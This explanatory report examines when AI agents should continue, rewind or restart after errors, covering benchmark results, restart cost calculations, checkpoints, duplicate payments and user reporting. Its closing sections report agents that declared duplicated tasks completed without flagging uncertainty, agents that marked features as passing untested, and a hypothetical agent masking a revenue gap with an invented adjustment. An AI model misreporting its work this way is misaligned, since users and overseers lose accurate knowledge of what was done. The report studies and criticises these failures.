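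This comparison is cleaner than the main one because both agents began in the same state. It also tested rewinding on hard cases, and 35 of the 50 runs still failed. The experiment did not include restarts, so it can't show whether a stuck agent should rewind or start over.

### A task where restarting lost good repairs

One MettleBench task shows how the strategies differ. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair the image-reading code in Astropy, an astronomy software library. It then had to catalogue a set of images, including six deliberately malformed files that it was not allowed to change.

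The continuing agent repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting. As described earlier, it overwrote the malformed files and couldn't recreate them exactly. It finished with 9 of 10 requirements met.

The restarting agent got the original files back every time, but also lost its library repairs and had to redo them. It restarted 26 times. Some attempts damaged the six files again, while others left out a changelog entry or an accounting record. The last attempt met 8 requirements, one fewer than the continuing agent.

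The rewinding agent made the same mistake with the setting. It then restored the six files and kept the repairs by going back to the checkpoint just before it ran the catalogue program. Its note explained what the setting had done. The agent chose the correct setting and met all 10 requirements.

The rewind worked because the good work came before the bad step and there was a checkpoint between them. If the library repairs had also been wrong, the agent would have had to go back further, and restarting would have discarded less additional work.

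### Whether restarting had a fair test

Zhuang and colleagues' restarting agent had to start over after every failed submission, however small the fault. The task with the leaked passwords ends with a report. If the restarting agent cleaned the history and recovered the lost work but forgot one section of the report, it would lose all its work, while the continuing and rewinding agents could add the missing section. The study did not test the more sensible policy of restarting only when repairs had stopped working.

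Restarting also requires the agent to get everything right in one submission. If an agent meets each of eight requirements 90% of the time, independently, it will meet all eight in only 43% of attempts (0.9^8). An agent that keeps its work only has to fix the parts that fell short.

The notes also differed, because the harness wrote the restarting agent's notes automatically from the check results, while the rewinding agent wrote its own. In the Astropy task, an automatic note could report that the six files had changed, but the agent's own note identified the setting that had changed them. Some of rewinding's advantage may therefore come from better notes. Researchers could test this by letting restarting agents write their own notes.

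An outside program reported the failure to every agent that failed and named the first unmet requirement. This help is often missing in real work, and agents that have to detect their own errors would probably do worse with any of these strategies. The agents also had no token limit, so the success rates don't compare the strategies at equal token use.

Finally, the choice of tasks may have favored restarting and rewinding over continuing. Many MettleBench tasks involve ordinary operations that an agent can't easily undo, such as rewriting a Git history or deleting a database column. Resetting the files can reverse damage that further repairs often can't. If Terminal-Bench 2.0 has fewer such operations, that would help explain why restarting did worse than continuing there.

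### Restarting only after a review

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoided several of these problems. The model reviews its own run when the agent asks for help or after a set number of steps. If it judges the current approach still promising, the agent continues. Otherwise, the system rewinds and adds notes on what the agent has learned. No outside checker reports which requirement the agent has missed.

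The researchers varied only the point the system goes back to. They used 271 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, with a limit of 100 steps per task.

| Response when the review finds a problem | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B | Average steps, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with notes | 34.0% | 75.6% | 31.7 |
| Restart with notes | 35.8% | 71.6% | 49.1 |
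| Rewind with notes, checkpoint chosen in one stage | 36.2% | 72.0% | 38.6 |
| Rewind with notes, checkpoint chosen in two stages | 36.7% | 79.7% | 39.2 |

For Qwen3-14B, the differences are too small to show which way of going back was best. For Qwen3.8-27B, restarting did worse than continuing, even though agents restarted only after a review and with the same kind of notes. The restarting agents took about 50% more steps than the continuing ones.

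The third row shows that rewinding depends heavily on choosing the right checkpoint. When Qwen3.8-27B picked one directly from the whole run, it did hardly better than by restarting. It did much better when it first narrowed the run to the stretch that had probably caused the problem, then chose the latest checkpoint in that stretch without the obstacle.

Notes mattered less here than in MettleBench. Withholding the agent's notes after a rewind lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 79.7% to 74.2%, again slightly below the rate for continuing with notes.

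Restarting did better than rewinding in one other test. Qwen3.8-27B solved 52.6% of the GAIA questions with Reflexion, which restarts a failed task with a written reflection, and 50.7% with Yu and colleagues' system. But Reflexion could use up to twice as many steps, because each of its two attempts had its own 24-step limit.

### Clean starts for agents that cannot undo the damage

Continuing works badly when an agent rarely fixes the error it inherits. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) saved 129 states from just after agents had made errors, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They then had 12 models continue from those states, usually with another model's history. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, fixed the error and finished the job properly in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with instructions for the repair.

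A smaller experiment by Dokme and colleagues comes close to comparing continuing with restarting. It tested ten open-weight models on 18 states from a benchmark in which the user makes a series of requests. In one condition, the models continued from the damaged state. In another, the harness first made the correct repair and added it to the history. The researchers also looked up how the same models had done on the same tasks from a clean start.

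Repairing the state raised task success by 44.4 points compared with continuing. A clean start raised it by about 34 points, 10.6 fewer than repair. That gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from the clean start doing 25.3 points worse than repair to 2.0 points better.

Without help, these models corrected only 4 of 370 errors in that benchmark. Restarting gave them much of the benefit of a perfect repair, and nobody had to find the error. However, the tasks were short and the simulated environment could be fully reset. GPT-6.1 Sol corrected 7 of 37 errors in the same benchmark, so a stronger model would probably gain less from restarting.

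### When restarting beat continuing

In the long tasks, restarting won in the three tests where continuing solved the fewest tasks (33.7%, 34.0% and 62.2%) and lost in the two where continuing solved the most (75.6% and 78.7%). This makes sense, because an agent that usually succeeds by continuing has more good work to lose. But this rough pattern rests on only five results from two studies, one of the wins was by less than two points, and the tasks also differed in how easily an agent could undo damage.

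Short programs don't follow this pattern. Devstral solved 94.5% of the HumanEval problems by continuing and still gained slightly from a later restart. Each problem had only one function to rewrite, so restarting put almost no good work at risk. Restarting a conversation also risks almost nothing when the user can restate the whole request in one message.

Rewinding did best on the long tasks because the agents could keep the work they had done before the error. This advantage disappears if the error is in the first few steps, since rewinding then means redoing nearly everything. It also shrinks if the agent can't tell which checkpoint is safe.

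## Calculating when a restart is worth its cost

The experimental results conflict on whether restarting beats continuing, partly because the answer depends on the resources each option takes and how often it works. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how these quantities combine. It assumes that attempts are independent, that a reliable check shows whether each one worked, and that the agent can keep trying until it succeeds.

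### A rule for choosing between a patch and a restart

If an attempt costs C steps and succeeds with probability s, the agent needs 1 ÷ s attempts on average, so

expected cost to success = C ÷ s

If each restart takes 40 steps and works half the time, restarting until one works takes 80 steps on average. The agent could first try a patch that takes 10 steps and works with probability q, then restart if the patch fails.

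expected cost with one patch first = 10 + (1 − q) × 80

This is below 80 when q is greater than 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%. In general, a patch is worth trying if its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the expected cost of restarting.

Adnan and Kuhn found that repairs of short programs tend to work less often with each attempt. If successive patches work 30%, 15% and 7.5% of the time, only the first two exceed the 12.5% threshold. Patching twice and then restarting takes an average of 10 + 0.7 × (10 + 0.85 × 80), or 64.6 steps. A third patch would raise the average to 67.

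A failed restart also leaves work that the agent can patch. If the agent can make the same two patches after every failed restart, the expected cost of restarting, V, satisfies

V = 40 + 0.5 × (10 + 0.7 × (10 + 0.85 × V))

Solving for V gives about 69 steps, which raises the threshold for a patch to 10 ÷ 69, or about 14.5%. The second patch, at 15%, is just above it. Skipping that patch would raise V by only 0.2 steps, so an agent with rough estimates loses little by stopping one patch early.

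How often restarts work matters much more. If they worked only 20% of the time and the agent made no patches after them, restarting would take 200 steps on average. The threshold would fall to 5%, and even the third patch would be worth trying.

### A model of contaminated retries

The rule assumes that a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one. Zhanfu Yang drops this assumption in *Why Retrying Fails*. In that model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. Every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability, p₁, because the failed attempts are still in the context. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is

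with contamination: 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

with clean restarts: 1 − (1 − p₀)^K

Yang applies the model to figures from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. Verdent's coding agent solved 76.1% of the benchmark's 500 bug-fixing tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. With p₀ = 0.761 and K = 3, the clean-restart formula gives 98.6%. The contamination formula gives the reported 81.2% if p₁ = 0.113. Assuming eight steps per attempt, Yang calculates that contamination made errors 7.1 times as likely at each step, and that clean restarts would solve about 21% more tasks.

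The close fit is not evidence of contamination, because Yang took p₀ from the first figure and solved for p₁ using the second. The formula would have matched any three-attempt result from 76.1% to 100%. The advantage of clean restarts also follows from the assumption that p₁ is lower than p₀.

The later attempts may not have been contaminated. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but does not say whether the agent could see its earlier attempts.

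Differences between tasks could produce the same two figures with entirely clean attempts, as in this invented mixture:

| Share of tasks | Chance of success per attempt | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.5% | 100% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| 13.8% | 33.3% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| 14.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks | | 76.1% | 81.2% |

In this mixture, the success rate falls from 76.1% on the first attempt to 12.8% on the second and 9.8% on the third, although no task becomes harder. The rate falls because only the harder tasks are left for later attempts, as in repeated debugging.

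Yang's theorem on how to divide a fixed number of steps, B, among attempts has a separate problem. If each attempt has T steps, with error rates ε₀ in the first attempt and ε₁ in later ones, the model's probability of failure is

(1 − (1 − ε₀)^T) × (1 − (1 − ε₁)^T)^(B/T − 1)

The proof minimises (1 − ε₀)^T × (1 − ε₁)^(B/T) instead of the probability that every attempt fails. It also has a sign error in the second derivative, so the recommended value of T maximises the product.

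In the model, shorter attempts are always better, because each is more likely to succeed and more of them fit in the budget. With Yang's fitted error rates and a budget of 24 steps, the theorem gives a length of about 14 steps per attempt, for a success rate of about 63%, but six attempts of four steps would succeed 98% of the time. A real agent can't simply cut its attempts to four steps, because the task may need more.

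### How unequal tasks limit repeated attempts

Agents show the same shortfall when every attempt starts fresh. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with no run having access to another. The table includes two of these agents, Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview, and two others for which Yang reports fresh retries. The last column shows what the clean-restart formula predicts if every task is equally hard.

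| Agent | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in five | Prediction for equally hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% |
| USEagent | 33.2% | 49.5% | 86.7% |
| OpenHands | 26.8% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

Fitting Yang's formula to the Devstral-2 figures gives a p₁ of about 0.10, close to the 0.113 for Verdent's agent. The formula would thus indicate severe contamination even in runs that could not affect one another. Yang attributes the gaps for USEagent and OpenHands to task difficulty, which could also explain Verdent's. Contamination may still have contributed, but measuring it would require running the same tasks with and without the failed attempts in the context.

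Devstral-2 also solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five attempts. If every task were equally hard, that figure would be about 10%. Another agent's results suggest a similar mix of tasks it solves reliably and tasks it doesn't. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent using GLM-5.1 attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

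The general formula for pass@k averages over the tasks:

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

Here pᵢ is the chance of solving task i in one attempt. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied this average in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), using mathematics problems and attempts to get past models' safeguards. For each task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k. But if enough tasks have a success rate near zero, the average shrinks only as a power of k, which is much slower.

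For example, if the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1 ÷ (k + 1). After nine attempts, that share is 10%, compared with 0.2% if every task had a 50% success rate.

For an agent that has already failed, s should therefore be the success rate of fresh attempts on tasks where the same agent failed before, not a benchmark's average success rate, which is usually higher.

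Someone with many tasks can use a failure to decide which task to try next. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proposes trying each task once, removing the solved ones and sending the others to the back of the queue. The paper proves that, on average, this solves more tasks for a given number of attempts than working on each task until it is solved, as long as the tasks differ in difficulty. The shop has only one ledger to convert, so this method doesn't help it choose between a patch and a restart.

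### What classical restart theory says

Computer scientists studied restarts long before language models. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman analysed algorithms that make random choices and always return a correct answer, but take an unpredictable time to do so. A fixed cutoff stops every run that hasn't finished after t steps and starts a new one. If X is the length of an uninterrupted run, then

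expected time with a cutoff = average of min(X, t) ÷ chance that X ≤ t

This is the cost rule again, with the average length of an attempt divided by its chance of success.

Restarts help when run times have a long tail, meaning a few runs take far longer than the rest. Suppose 80% of runs finish in 10 steps and 20% take 1,000. The average is 208 steps without restarts. Restarting any run that hasn't finished by step 10 lowers the average to 10 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5 steps.

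Restarting doesn't change the expected time to finish if run time is memoryless, meaning that a run has the same chance p of finishing at every step, however long it has already taken. With a cutoff of t steps, an attempt lasts (1 − (1 − p)^t) ÷ p steps on average and has a 1 − (1 − p)^t chance of finishing. Dividing the first by the second gives an expected time of 1 ÷ p for every cutoff. But if every run takes exactly 50 steps, a cutoff at step 40 prevents any from finishing.

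*Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) shows that restarts help if the median run time is less than half the mean, because a cutoff at the median brings the expected time to at most twice the median. Restarts can also help when this condition isn't met. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that, under mild conditions, some cutoff helps whenever run times are long-tailed. However, a badly chosen cutoff can be much worse than never restarting.

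Luby and colleagues also found a schedule for when the distribution of run times is unknown. Its runs last 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in some basic unit of time, and its expected time exceeds that of the best fixed cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) tried the schedule on a search that uses a language model, with 15 runs of 5 to 40 iterations each.

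This guarantee doesn't help much when the budget is small. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) used recorded coding runs to simulate such schedules with a total of 30 model calls per task. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate was 46% to 67%, compared with 83% for one uninterrupted run. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved no tasks because none of its successful runs was short enough to fit in the schedule.

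Agents also differ from these algorithms in that they can stop with a wrong answer. But their recovery times appear to have a long tail, at least for the errors they eventually fix.

### What to measure in agents

An agent should compare its chance of success if it continues with its chance if it restarts, given the steps it has left. Estimating these chances requires many runs of the same task, with a record of when each one succeeds. Restarting may help if an unfinished run becomes less likely to succeed at its next step as it gets longer, but if success becomes more likely, stopping a long run may discard work that was about to succeed.

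Jain and Vedam made these measurements on seven bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, with five runs per bug for each of two models. Restarting any run that hadn't succeeded after 16 calls raised Luna's estimated success rate by 2.29 percentage points but lowered DeepSeek's by 42.29. All of Luna's successful runs had finished by call 16, while many of DeepSeek's took longer.

Even Luna's gain came from a single failed run, and it didn't recur on 12 new tasks. The researchers also compared continuing with restarting at six points in each task's runs. With only five runs per task and model, none of the 103 comparisons with data clearly favoured either choice under their strict statistical test. They would need 90 failures and no successes to conclude by the same method that a success rate is below 10%.

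A monitor that predicts failure doesn't remove the need to measure how well restarts work. Suppose half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and a monitor correctly identifies 90% of the failures and 90% of the successes. If the harness restarts every run the monitor flags, and a restart succeeds with probability p, the change in the success rate is

0.5 × 0.9 × p − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − p)

As with other interventions, the formula subtracts the runs that restarts disrupt from the runs they rescue. With the same monitor accuracy in each case, the result is a loss of 5 points if restarts never work, no change if they work 10% of the time, and a gain of 35 points if they work 80% of the time.

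It is hard to tell early which attempt at a task will fail. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded attempts at coding tasks by three open-weight models. Attempts at the same task usually had the same outcome, with an intraclass correlation of 0.71 to 0.82 (1 means they always do). After 20,000 tokens, the paper's monitors did no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, although most attempts in the main collection had already run tests by then.

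The researchers then used the recorded runs to estimate what would happen if the harness stopped some attempts at that point and used the remaining tokens to start over. They tried 224 combinations of model, harness, token limit and stopping rule. In 216 of them, continuing was better on success or cost and no worse on the other. Seven were ties, and in the remaining one, restarting raised the share of tasks solved by 0.0033 percentage points at a higher cost.

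With a limit of 75,000 tokens, one agent solved 28.7% of tasks when it continued every run. When the harness restarted the less promising half of the runs, the agent solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens. Each restarted run had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the code again.

These results concern runs that had not visibly failed and could still succeed if left alone. Once the bank statement shows that the shop's agent has the wrong total, the agent can no longer just continue and has to either repair the report or redo it.

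### What the cost rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the agent detects every failure. If its check accepts 20% of wrong results, the effect depends on how often attempts succeed.

| Attempt | Works | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 50% | 10% | 17% |
| First patch | 30% | 14% | 32% |
| Second patch | 15% | 17% | 53% |

The faulty check makes every option appear to take fewer steps. Restarts appear to take 40 ÷ 0.6, or about 67 steps, instead of 80. But more than half of the second patches that pass the check are wrong. An agent that can't check its result reliably therefore has a reason to restart sooner than it would under the rule, even though work done after a restart can also pass with errors.

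The rule also assumes that a failed attempt produces nothing useful. The restart's 40 steps include redoing correct work, but the rule doesn't account for the risk that the agent runs out of steps halfway through and has less to deliver than before. The shop could still use a report with one wrong chart but might have no use for half of a new one.

A deadline can also change how the options rank. If the agent in the example has 45 steps left, one restart gives it a 50% chance of success. If it patches first, it won't have enough steps left to restart. Four patches, each half as likely to work as the one before, give it only a 47% chance overall.

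Restarts aren't independent if the attempts share a cause of failure, such as an unclear request, a missing program or something the model doesn't know. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, reports that one model scored 0.10 in each of three runs, which suggests a cause that retrying doesn't remove.

Suppose such a cause affects 20% of tasks, and restarts work half the time on the rest. The first restart then works 40% of the time. If it fails, the second works 33% of the time, the third 25%, and the fourth 17%, because each failure makes a shared cause more likely. The expected cost of restarting until one attempt succeeds is infinite, since no number of restarts will solve the affected tasks. After a few failures, the agent should change something that all the attempts had in common, such as by asking the shop how to treat refunds.

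## What a restart must keep and what it cannot undo

A restart discards the agent's work but must keep the original input, the user's requirements and whatever the agent has reliably learned. It can't reverse anything the agent did outside its saved files. If the shop's agent has already emailed the wrong report to an accountant, the accountant will still have it even if the second attempt is correct.

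### Restarting the ledger job

For the ledger, a careful restart has six steps:

1. Protect the original. Before the first attempt, the harness stores a read-only copy of the ledger outside the agent's working folder. Before the second, it confirms that the ledger still matches that copy.
2. Stop the old run completely, including any scripts in the background. A leftover script could write the faulty spreadsheet into the clean folder.
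3. Restore the files and the context together. The new attempt starts with only the ledger in its folder and only the standing instructions and the shop's request in its context. The harness moves the old spreadsheet, charts and summary to an archive that the agent can't read, in case the second attempt fails and the shop needs a draft to correct by hand.
4. Add a short note on what the first attempt established.
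5. Change something that could affect the result. The note may be enough if it explains how the ledger records refunds. If the request doesn't make clear whether refunds count, the agent should ask the shop before it starts.
6. Check the row count and monthly totals against the ledger, not against the note.

AgentRewind handles the second step by ending the old process and starting a new one, which has only what the harness saved to disk. The third step matters because restoring both the files and the context worked much better than restoring either alone, as Zhuang and colleagues found.

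### What the note should hold

A useful note lists the requirements, the facts the agent has verified, and the approaches it has ruled out and why. It should also give the evidence for each entry, so that the agent can tell facts from guesses when it restarts.

| Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shop wants net revenue, with refunds subtracted | The shop's answer to a question |
| The ledger has 1,160 sales and 40 refunds | A count of the original ledger |
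| Refunds appear as negative amounts | The refund rows in the ledger |
| Keeping only positive amounts drops the refunds | The first spreadsheet had 1,160 rows |
| The old columns match the new ones as listed | Not checked since step 2 |

The reasons matter because an agent can rule out a good approach by mistake. If the note said only that converting the ledger with a script had failed, the next attempt might copy 1,200 rows by hand, even though only the filter was wrong.

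The note can also carry a false belief into the second attempt. Suppose the agent blamed the $30,000 gap on bank fees in its first attempt and recorded this as a fact. In the second attempt, it could drop the refunds again and hide the gap with a $30,000 adjustment. The belief is harder to question after a restart because the new context lacks the reasoning that would show it was a guess.

Wang and colleagues propose storing each fact with its source, the time it was observed, its uncertainty and a list of the conclusions that depend on it. If a fact turns out to be wrong, the agent can then find what else to correct. Claude judged that recording the source of stored facts would have been the most direct safeguard in 20 of the 95 failed runs they studied, more than any other measure. Many of those runs involved invented facts, which a rule against storing unsourced claims would have rejected.

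Notes can also grow too long. In Zhuang and colleagues' restart condition, the harness added a block to the notes file after every failed attempt, and the file reached a few hundred lines on the tasks with the most restarts. Rewriting the notes each time would keep them short and let the agent remove entries it has since disproved. The notes should describe failed calls without quoting them, since quoting a call can lead the agent to repeat it.

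### Actions outside the saved state

Suppose that, before noticing the error, the agent had also entered the $480,000 in an online accounts database, paid the sales manager a 2% commission of $9,600, and emailed the summary to the accountant. The correct commission is $9,000. An agent that restarted from the original request, with no record of these actions, could pay the $9,000 as well, for a total of $18,600.

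*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults in business software, classifies the effects of actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. The three actions here roughly fit these classes, in that order.

| Action | What remains after a restart | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Entering $480,000 in the database | The wrong figure | Replace it with $450,000 and correct anything that used it |
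| Paying $9,600 | An overpayment of $600 | Recover $600 or deduct it from the next commission |
| Emailing the summary | The accountant's copy | Send a correction |

Recovering the $600 is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it. Compensation can fail, for instance if the manager has left the company and won't return the money. Even when it works, it may not remove all the harm. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer still paid twice.

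Wang and colleagues report that agents restored from checkpoints have repeated actions that had already taken effect. To prevent this, the harness should keep a log of outside actions somewhere a restore cannot erase it, and give the log to the new attempt along with the note.

Delaying outside actions until the work has passed its final check is safer still. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, a system that holds outgoing actions in a queue and checks them together before releasing any. If the shop's harness had held the email, the payment and the database entry this way, nothing would have needed compensating after the restart.

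A restore can miss things inside the working folder too. AgentRewind doesn't restore a Git history kept at the top level of that folder. After a rewind, the files return to their earlier state, but the history still contains the commits (saved versions) from the abandoned attempt. Only 2 of the 82 MettleBench tasks had a Git repository at the top level of the folder.

### Why a reworded request can run twice

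Some services let the sender attach an idempotency key to a request, a label that identifies one intended action. If two requests arrive with the same key, the service carries out only the first and returns the same result for both.

Agents complicate this because the model writes the request again on each attempt. Wang and colleagues point out that a key derived from the original request may not match the new version. Suppose the harness computes the key from the text of a payment request. If the model writes "Commission 2025" on the first attempt and "Sales commission for the year" on the second, the keys differ and the service pays twice.

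The harness could store a key based on the payment's purpose, such as "sales-manager-commission-2025", in the log and reuse it. Li's simulated billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, rejects a request that repeats a key with different details. A second request for $9,000 would therefore fail, preventing the double payment and alerting the agent to the first payment.

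Li tested nine recent models on simulated services that sometimes failed to confirm a request. When the service had completed the request but its confirmation was lost, the six leading models usually looked up the result before trying again, and they caused duplicates in only 0.5% of cases. When the request was still in progress, the lookup found nothing, and they caused duplicates in 56% of cases. Duplicates were about as common in OpenAI's Codex CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI as in a minimal harness running the same models.

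For the four models that Li tested both ways, letting every service accept keys cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of cases without being told to. Among retries sent while the first request was still in progress, none of the 432 that reused the same key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 that followed a request without a key did. Both retries in which the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, also caused duplicates.

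Keys prevent duplicate actions only if the service checks them. Sah and colleagues tested two small Llama models on 12 workflows in which the confirmation of a completed action was lost. Retrying without keys caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Attaching keys lowered the rate only to 45%, because they prevented duplicates in the three workflows whose services checked them but not in the other nine.

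Both studies tested retries within a single run. A restarted agent may do worse, because it begins with a clean context and has no reason to look for an earlier request unless the harness supplies the log.

### Checkpoints, Git and progress files

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user message, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the shop gave the whole ledger task in one message, the only checkpoint would come before step 1, and the user couldn't use it to return to the state after step 2. AgentRewind's more frequent checkpoints would let the user return to that state.

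Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. It misses changes made by shell commands, and it usually misses edits by subagents (separate agents that the main one starts for part of the work) and changes that people make outside Claude Code. When a tracked path is a link to another file, the rewind skips it and shows a warning.

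Anthropic therefore tells users to keep using version control, such as Git. A commit can save a file no matter which program wrote it, including a spreadsheet produced by a script. The agent could commit its files after step 2 and again after each checked result, which would give the shop more versions to return to. But Git doesn't save the conversation, so the harness or the user has to restore that separately.

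Anthropic has described a way to keep the record in files for projects that outlast one conversation. According to a summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), a first agent uses the request to create a list of features, a progress file, a Git repository and a setup script. Each feature has a flag that records whether it passes its tests. These files carry the same risk as a note, because an agent that marks a feature as passing without running its tests will mislead the next agent.

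### Advice on when to start fresh

Anthropic's guide to Claude Code recommends clearing the session after two failed corrections of the same problem and writing a more specific prompt that includes what the user has learned. It states that a clean session with a better prompt "almost always" does better than a long one full of corrections, but gives no measurements. Because the advice changes both the context and the prompt, an improvement wouldn't show how much came from clearing the context. For a first mistake, Anthropic's support page suggests telling Claude what is wrong.

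The `/clear` command resets the conversation but doesn't change any files, so in the ledger case the user would also have to remove the faulty spreadsheet and everything made from it.

Advice about clearing the context can go out of date. An engineer at Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it approached what it believed was its context limit. Summarising the conversation didn't solve the problem, so the harness started fresh agents with a structured handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, and the engineer removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to argue that developers should keep questioning the assumptions about a model that they build into their harnesses. The resets dealt with early stopping, so newer models may still benefit from a restart after an error.

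### What to tell the user

Agents often fail to report this kind of damage. Li examined 1,279 runs in which an agent caused a duplicate. In 90% of them, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain, so the user had no reason to look for a problem.

An agent that finds an error in an earlier report should tell the user at once, before it starts the repair, because the user may already be acting on the wrong figure. It should also ask before discarding files that the user may have edited. The shop's agent could write:

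> The net revenue of $480,000 in my report is wrong because I left out 40 refunds worth $30,000, so the report isn't safe to use. I have already sent it to your accountant, entered the figure in your accounts database and overpaid a commission by $600. I plan to redo the spreadsheet from your original ledger and keep the old files in an archive. Have you changed any of those files? Would you like me to send the accountant a correction?

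When the new version is ready, the agent should say what has changed and which outside actions still need correcting. Anthropic advises users to ask for evidence, such as the command the agent ran and its output, instead of a claim of success. Here, the agent could show the row counts and monthly totals from both the ledger and the new spreadsheet, and list anything it has not checked.
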